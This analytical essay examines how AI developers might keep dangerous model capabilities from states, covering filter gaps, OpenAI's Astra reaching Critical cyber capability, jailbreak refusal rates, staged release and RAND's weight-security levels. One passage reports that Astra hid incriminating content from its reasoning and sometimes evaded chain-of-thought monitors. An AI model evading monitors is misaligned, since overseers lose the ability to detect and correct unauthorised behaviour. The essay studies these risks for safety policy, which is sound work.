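When Anthropic discovered the problem, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and 378 came from exercises in which contractors tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

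That is probably right about ordinary contractors, but the check was weaker against someone a state might send. The exercises would have been the best place for such a person to hide, since everyone in them was supposed to ask dangerous questions. If three of those 378 transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all three about 78% of the time. Even a careful reader might not tell a spy's questions from a tester's.

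In a second incident on the same platforms, a few contractors used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, a stronger model that was exposed for about two weeks without its biological filters. Anthropic's own monitoring had not found the problem. The company learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while the filter gap was still open, and had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed at the time from very low to low. It also now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. A control argument has to cover every route to the model, and Anthropic overlooked one that 50,000 people were using. An inability claim wouldn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on filters.

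### OpenAI gives up the claim for Astra

OpenAI had to rely on controls once it concluded that its newest model was capable of very serious cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest cyber level in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can do either of two things:

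- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

The August statement, like a safety case, put the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra was dangerous enough to count as Critical, though it hadn't shown that it was. It tightened security and paused whatever internal work with Astra did not yet meet the new requirements.

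By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. During that test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it turned unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system into working attacks. OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so.

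This verdict is firmer than Anthropic's verdicts on biological weapons because OpenAI could watch the model succeed. OpenAI also didn't need to know anything about states, since the threshold describes what the model does alone, regardless of what any user could already do. The verdict therefore doesn't establish how much Astra would add to the work of a leading intelligence service, but it does mean that OpenAI can't tell the public the model is incapable of such attacks.

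OpenAI released Astra two days later, arguing that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes several of them, including trained refusals that become stricter for users the company considers high-risk. In tests with known types of jailbreak, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a user can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also has filters and monitoring that could catch repeated attempts, but the calculation shows why it can't rely on refusals alone against a state willing to keep trying.

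Monitoring a model's written reasoning may be getting harder. OpenAI uses automated monitors to check this reasoning for signs of unauthorised behaviour. It found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors in adversarial tests. OpenAI built these monitors mainly to catch a model acting against instructions, so the finding is less relevant to catching a hostile customer, but it does weaken one of the safeguards OpenAI relies on.

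### Keeping the strongest functions for selected users

OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. Everyone else got a version that refuses such work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could also block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

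In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a more capable and more tightly restricted model, a version of Astra trained specifically for security research. Only selected customers of Daybreak Red, the programme's tier for authorised work such as testing systems by attacking them, can use it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* lists security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco as early users. OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches what each user is allowed to do, and by default accepts automated requests only from approved networks.

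Limited release is probably the best deployment control against states, because a state has to pass as an approved customer before it can try to get past the filters. There is a little evidence that it works. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed every time, though an intelligence service would be a harder test. Anthropic also found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, although Fable had been public for only about three months when the reporting period ended.

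GPT-6 Cyber also affects how far a test of the general model, Astra, can be trusted. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), OpenAI says it outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. Specialised training therefore made Astra better at these tasks than the version OpenAI released in September. Similar training had made little difference in OpenAI's 2025 study of its open-weight model. If Astra had scored just below Critical in September, this improvement might have made an inability claim false within about two months.

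The new model's search of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, covered 948 flaws and cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw. International Business Times reports that 588 of them were previously unknown, though outsiders have done little to verify OpenAI's results. Going by RAND's scale, a leading state-sponsored group can spend several times $1.2 million on one operation, so a state that had the model could afford such a search.

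The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers object to limits on Daybreak Blue because they put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The objection has some merit, but a restricted release also gives defenders time to fix the flaws the model finds. OpenAI sent software maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. A state that gets an equally capable model a year later won't be able to use those flaws against systems that have installed the fixes. The same delay would give defenders less protection in biology, which has no equivalent of a software update that would make a newly designed pathogen harmless.

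## Whether protecting the weights can replace the claim

Deployment controls stop working once a state has its own copy of a model. If a developer could reliably keep its weights away from states, it would no longer have to show that the model is useless to them. It could rely on weight security to prevent theft and on deployment controls to limit what customers do. In 2024 RAND published a scheme for rating such security. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, says the scheme has strongly influenced AI companies' policies. He is policy director at METR and advises companies on writing such policies.

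### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six national security officials and eight senior security staff from leading AI companies. It identified 38 ways to steal weights, including tricking employees, bribery and armed break-ins, and asked the experts how feasible each would be for the five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5. It then defined a security level to match each class and listed the minimum measures for reaching it.

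| Level | What it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary commercial security, such as multifactor login |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying harder, two independent layers of defence |
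| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

A developer worried about states needs at least SL4, because many of the world's intelligence agencies can run OC4 operations. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably out of reach for the first three classes of attacker but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may never have considered them.

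The word "most" in the last two rows is important because SL4 could stop nearly every operation and a state that kept trying could still steal the weights. If each layer of defence independently stopped half the operations that reached it, four layers would let through about 6% of operations (0.5⁴) and eight would let through about 0.4%. A state that tried ten times would have a 48% chance of succeeding at least once against four layers and a 4% chance against eight. Real layers aren't fully independent, since one corrupt administrator might get past several at once.

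RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the levels that matter against states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. RAND describes its lists of measures as a starting point, so a company that has implemented everything on the SL4 list still has to show that it can resist the attackers SL4 is meant to stop.

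### What companies have reached

Companies don't state their security levels publicly, according to *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and model weights that was given after RAND's report. The speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though companies were moving away from this. A company that allowed it would not meet even SL2.

Anthropic's published standard gives some idea of the security one leading company aims for. As revised in May 2025, its ASL-3 standard excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered, while RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as senior as a leading member of the research team. ASL-3 was therefore the weaker standard against insiders, although Anthropic's actual security may be better than its standard. In July 2026 Anthropic still promised no more than ASL-3 strength, even for models that cross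 its novel-weapons threshold.

Anthropic doesn't claim that it could stop a determined state, and it acknowledged this about Mythos 5 in June 2026. A company that made a stronger claim would have to explain how it had reached a level of security that RAND considered impossible in 2024 and that specialists were still working towards in 2026.

### What SL5 would take

The most detailed plan for reaching SL5, the top level, comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 and made up of engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and data centre operators. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The group published its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such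 as secure buildings and new hardware.

Under the draft, a company would develop and run its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves" within that network, each in a single building and running only approved software. A physical limit on outgoing data would prevent anyone from sending the weights out quickly, even if every other defence had failed. People would have to carry larger amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives.

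An example with invented numbers shows how such a limit would slow a thief but also restrict use of the model. If the weights take up two terabytes and the enclave can send out ten gigabytes a day, a thief who used the entire allowance would need 200 days. The company would have a good chance of noticing, although an OC5 operation can last for years. But ten gigabytes is only about 2.5 billion tokens of text, so if the model had 100 million users a day, each would get about 25 tokens, or 19 words. A company could run many enclaves, each with its own allowance, but every extra copy of the weights would be another target.

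A company that sells access to a model over the internet can't keep that model completely disconnected. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some considered the limits an extremely useful defence that would do little harm to legitimate work, and others thought they were ineffective and would harm it severely. The same constraint helps explain why Thiergart and colleagues designed their network for training and internal use. They expect the first users of SL5 to be companies close to fully automating AI research, whose models may be worth more inside the company than as a product.

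Some of the necessary hardware doesn't exist yet. The chips that run AI models would have to protect the weights even if an attacker controlled the computer around them or had the chip in hand. Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, still relies on a separate processor for some of this protection, and manufacturers don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, so a company that waits until it has a dangerous model to ask for them won't get them in time.

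Staff vetting is another obstacle. The draft has five tiers of it, but Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help. They also don't know whether encrypted connections between distant sites can withstand an attack by a state. If the connections can't, training one model across several data centres may become impractical.

Much of the burden of protecting the weights is slower work. Painter describes startups with fewer than 30 employees that had reached the forefront of AI research, and says such a startup might have to stop its work and move its whole team onto security. Large companies can hire security staff, but RAND expects even SL4 to require significant sacrifices in productivity and convenience. If only one company made these sacrifices, it would fall behind its rivals, which is the collective-action problem that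 Anthropic cites.

As part of its plan for automated research, Anthropic also promises to fund and complete "moonshot R&D" projects that look for unconventional ways to achieve unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers. It had selected two projects and begun work on them by April 2026. In May, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) gave target dates in September. Anthropic keeps some details of its plans out of the public version, partly to avoid informing attackers. Because these are research goals, they are evidence that Anthropic takes the problem seriously and doesn't yet have a solution.

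### Known leaks and break-ins

The public record contains leaks of weights but no confirmed theft by a state. RAND cites press reports about a Meta model that leaked online in March 2023 and a Mistral model leak that the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. Both leaks became known after the models had spread, whereas a state would have every reason to keep stolen weights to itself.

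Companies have also lost other material. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that in March 2026 security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files that anyone could open through public web addresses. The files came from Anthropic's website content management system and included a draft blog post about an unreleased model. The report doesn't suggest that they included weights, and a company may well protect its weights far better than its website drafts. But the exposure required no sophisticated attacker, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts thought even amateurs could exploit this kind of mistake.

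There is better evidence about state attacks on other well-defended targets. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* describes Chinese operations that broke into systems at Microsoft, the US State Department and American telecommunications companies. It also cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which measured a 150% rise in China-related activity in 2024. Some of that rise could come from better detection. Even so, AI companies, most of them much younger than these organisations, are probably no harder to break into.

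A developer's own records can't settle whether its weights have been stolen either. According to RAND, most intrusions by sophisticated groups last for years before anyone discovers them, so a company that truthfully reports finding no theft still can't infer that none has happened.

### Why a developer might prefer to rely on security

Protecting the weights would let a developer avoid several of the hardest questions about a state's weapons programme, such as how many virologists the country has, what is in its secret files, and how much time a model would save the programme. The same protection would cover biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons, while an inability claim needs separate evidence for each. It would also keep working as the model improved, although a more capable model would attract more determined thieves.

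The developer would still have to judge how good a state is at theft. States keep this secret too, but hacking leaves more public evidence than weapons research does. RAND found real examples of the vast majority of the 38 methods of theft it lists. A company can also hire former intelligence officers to attack its systems, then fix the weaknesses they find. Finding out what a foreign laboratory can do is much harder, and the company can't change the laboratory's abilities.

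Good security also preserves the advantage that Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators have over attackers who lack the weights. But evaluators can lose this advantage without a theft, because many companies let customers fine-tune closed models through a paid service. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research showing that customers could use fine-tuning to undo a closed model's safety training. But the developer runs the service, so it can inspect the training data and refuse a job. A developer that wants to preserve the evaluators' advantage should therefore restrict fine-tuning as well as protect the weights.

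### Whether security can be ready in time

Most companies' policies require stronger security only when a model reaches a capability threshold. Painter defends this arrangement because people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can still agree on how to respond to them. He has also seen it lead companies to hire security staff earlier than they otherwise would. If a company isn't ready when a model reaches a threshold, the policy should make the company stop development until it is ready.

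But a company that follows this policy still relies on an inability claim until the model reaches the threshold. Before then, it protects the weights less well because it believes they wouldn't help the attackers it can't keep out. Anthropic's 2025 exemption for states, which was circular, worked this way. Security can replace the inability claim later, but the developer has to recognise when to make the switch, and tests with novices may miss that point.

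Painter expects that moment to become harder to recognise. He describes tests in which METR gave AI agents research tasks meant to take people eight hours. The agents already did about as well as people did in their first two hours, so he expected even tasks that had taken months to write to become too easy for models. He suggests that companies may need other triggers for stronger security, such as how people use a model or reports of incidents. For weapons, though, strengthening security only after an incident may be too late.

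Security also takes longer to build than a model takes to become dangerous. Even under the Task Force's plan, a company would need up to six months to switch on SL5, after years of preparation. In August 2026 OpenAI went from saying that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra to releasing the model in less than four weeks. A company that waited for such a warning before starting to switch on SL5 would keep the weights on less secure servers for months.

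If someone steals a copy of the weights during those months, the developer can still secure its servers and withdraw the model from customers, but the thief keeps the copy. Theft is therefore harder to remedy than misuse of a service, where the developer can respond to what it finds. A state with some foresight also has reason to steal early, before the developer has finished its tests and strengthened its defences.

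*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing advanced models the way American regulators certify aircraft, would address this by requiring security before a large training run begins. The regulator would approve the developer's security measures and its forecast of the model's capabilities, then monitor the training. The proposal's reasons for starting so early are the risk of theft and the tendency of some abilities to appear suddenly. RAND also mentions that developers could apply strong protection by default to potentially dangerous models that nobody has assessed yet.

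Of these arrangements, only protection by default removes the need for an interim inability claim. It would be expensive, because the developer would have to secure many models that turn out to be harmless even in a state's hands. A reasonable compromise might be to apply it only to models trained with much more computing power than any earlier one, or likely to be much more capable for other reasons. The developer would then need an inability claim only for its weaker models, where there is more room for error.

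### Proving that a state can't get in

A claim that a company can resist top-tier states has much the same weakness as a claim that a model can't help them. If the company hires people to attack its systems and they fail, that shows only that this team didn't find a way in. RAND gives many examples of states that developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them, and warns that its assessment may underestimate the threat.

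The experts' ratings reflect this. They agreed much more about what the three weaker classes of attacker could do than about OC4 and OC5, and disagreed especially about whether attackers can read secrets from a machine's electrical or radio emissions. RAND is suitably cautious in defining SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, which is weaker than saying it would stop them.

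Painter also notes a debate over whether a company can keep a determined state out or only delay it. In a safety case, the claim that the weights are secure gets weaker each year the model exists, because the state can keep trying to steal them. A claim that theft would probably take at least a year is easier to support, and it may be enough if the capability will be widely available by then.

In one respect, though, a developer can give better evidence about security than about inability. It designs the building, network and hardware, so it can add barriers that work the same way whoever the attacker is. For example, a cable that can carry only ten gigabytes a day won't carry more, however skilled the attacker's programmers are. There is no equally hard limit on how well a state could use a model. But the attacker can still look for another route, such as a person who walks out with a drive,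 so the developer has to argue that it has found every route. RAND stresses that strong defences against one kind of attack don't compensate for weak defences against another.

For a capable model, weight security is a better basis than an inability claim for a safety case about most states, provided the developer has reached something like SL4. Neither claim is currently well supported for the most capable states. A company can't publish its full defences without helping attackers, so the public would have to rely on trusted reviewers, as with classified tests of models.

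### Models that anyone can download

Protecting the weights can't help with an open-weight model. RAND left such models out of its scheme because guarding one copy of a freely available file achieves nothing. Deployment controls don't apply either, since the user runs the model. A developer arguing that the model itself is safe in a state's hands must therefore rely almost entirely on an inability claim.

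OpenAI made such an argument for gpt-oss-120b in 2025, based on its attempt to retrain the model to be as dangerous as possible. But OpenAI's danger threshold for biology concerned novices, so the biology part of the argument doesn't extend to states.

A developer can also base an inability argument on having left dangerous material out of the training data. This argument is promising when the state has moderate resources and lacks the missing knowledge, but poor when the state has kept the results of an old weapons programme, because it may have exactly the data the developer removed.

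Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell tests from real use, which means dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. If an inability claim turns out to be wrong, the developer of a closed model can withdraw it or add filters, but nobody can recall an open model. Better training methods can also make old weights more useful. An inability claim for an open model therefore needs a wider safety margin than one for a closed model with the same test results.

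A developer can argue that the benefits of publishing a model outweigh the risk, instead of claiming inability. Gomes makes a broader version of this argument. Most countries can't train a leading model, and only 30 have public cloud services that offer the necessary chips, so open models are often their best way to develop AI without depending on foreign companies. He argues that if governments restrict these models without offering an alternative, people will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and other options with weaker oversight. He would instead put safeguards in the hardware, such as chips that can prove what they are running, and create an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's, which inspects nuclear facilities.

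Gomes's argument is strongest for businesses, universities and civilian agencies, which might well accept supervision in return for cheap access. It is weaker for a weapons programme, which would want to avoid supervision under any policy. The hardware safeguards would also have to cover chips that states already own. Gomes acknowledges this problem, and the network he describes, which smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, suggests that new chips would be hard to control too. Running models is also getting cheaper. He cites a 280-fold fall in the price of matching the 2022 model GPT-3.5 in under two years, so even a programme with few chips could use older open models.

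Developers could reduce the risk by releasing a model in stages. They could offer it first as a service, watch how state-linked users behave, give defenders time to fix the software flaws it can find, and publish the weights only later. This would give developers evidence that no test before release can provide, though the most careful weapons programmes would wait until they could download the weights.

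### How far behind open models are

The value of protecting a closed model depends partly on how soon a state could download an equivalent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months overall. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Both estimates are shorter than the "less than a year" that Bengio and colleagues gave in February 2026.

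If open models lag the leading company by four months, perfect security at that company would keep a capability from states for only about four months. That is less than 7% of a five-year weapons programme. The delay may be more useful against hacking, because software companies can fix many flaws in that time. The short lag may also mean that a developer doesn't have to resist states indefinitely. An OC4 operation can take a year, and if open models catch up sooner, a state may decide that theft isn't worth the trouble and the risk of exposure.

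The average can mislead, though, because an open model may match a closed one on general benchmarks and still be worse at the particular science a programme needs. The lag could also grow if the developers of open models started to withhold those that might help weapons programmes. A state would then have nothing equivalent to download, and the same security at the leading company would give protection for much longer. Distillation could shorten the lag again.

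The estimates also don't measure how far open models trail unreleased ones. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for three months before it sells access, and an equivalent open model appears four months after that. A state that waited for the open model would get the capability seven months after the company did, while one that stole the weights at the start would have it immediately. The Cipher Brief argues that unreleased models are attractive targets for this reason. Weight security is therefore most valuable before release, when outsiders know least about the model.

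### States that build their own

A few states don't have to steal or download a strong model, because companies on their own territory make them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, despite American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, and claimed that it rivalled leading American systems at a fraction of the cost. RAND notes that companies have a much harder time protecting their weights from a government willing to use its powers against companies at home. An American developer's security has no effect on what the Chinese government can obtain from Chinese companies.

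Painter says that after DeepSeek's success companies asked what they should do if dangerous models already existed elsewhere. METR's early proposal covered this case by letting a company continue past its own limits if it believed that the risk was already intolerably high and that stopping would only make things worse. The company would have to warn the authorities, push for government action and tell its staff and the public why it was continuing. This is a reasonable rule for emergencies, but a company that uses it concedes that neither inability nor security is protecting anyone from those other models.

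Protecting the weights still keeps a rival from gaining whatever the leading model can do that its own best model can't. It also keeps the leading model from the much larger number of states that can't build their own. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15%, which leaves around a tenth for everyone else. Those other countries include the moderately resourced states that may have the most to gain from stolen weights.

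Against a top-tier rival, a developer has to protect more than its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examine the theft of algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Someone can pass on such an insight in a conversation or read it off a screen, so it is harder to guard than terabytes of weights. Only a state with enough computing power, data and engineers can use it. A state with its own strong models has all of these, so good weight security may lead it to steal insights instead.

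Progress in those methods also makes imitation cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, the computing needed falls to an eighth in two years. RAND gives a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, so a model of the same quality would have cost less than $10 million two years later if the price of computing had stayed the same. Protecting any particular model therefore becomes less useful as other states become able to afford an equivalent.

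This might change if a company automated AI research, the case that Thiergart and colleagues had most in mind. A state that stole a model capable of improving its successors could keep advancing, and a lead of a few months could grow instead of disappearing. States that already had strong models and plenty of chips would be best placed to use the stolen model. They are also the hardest to keep out, and weight security would matter most against them.
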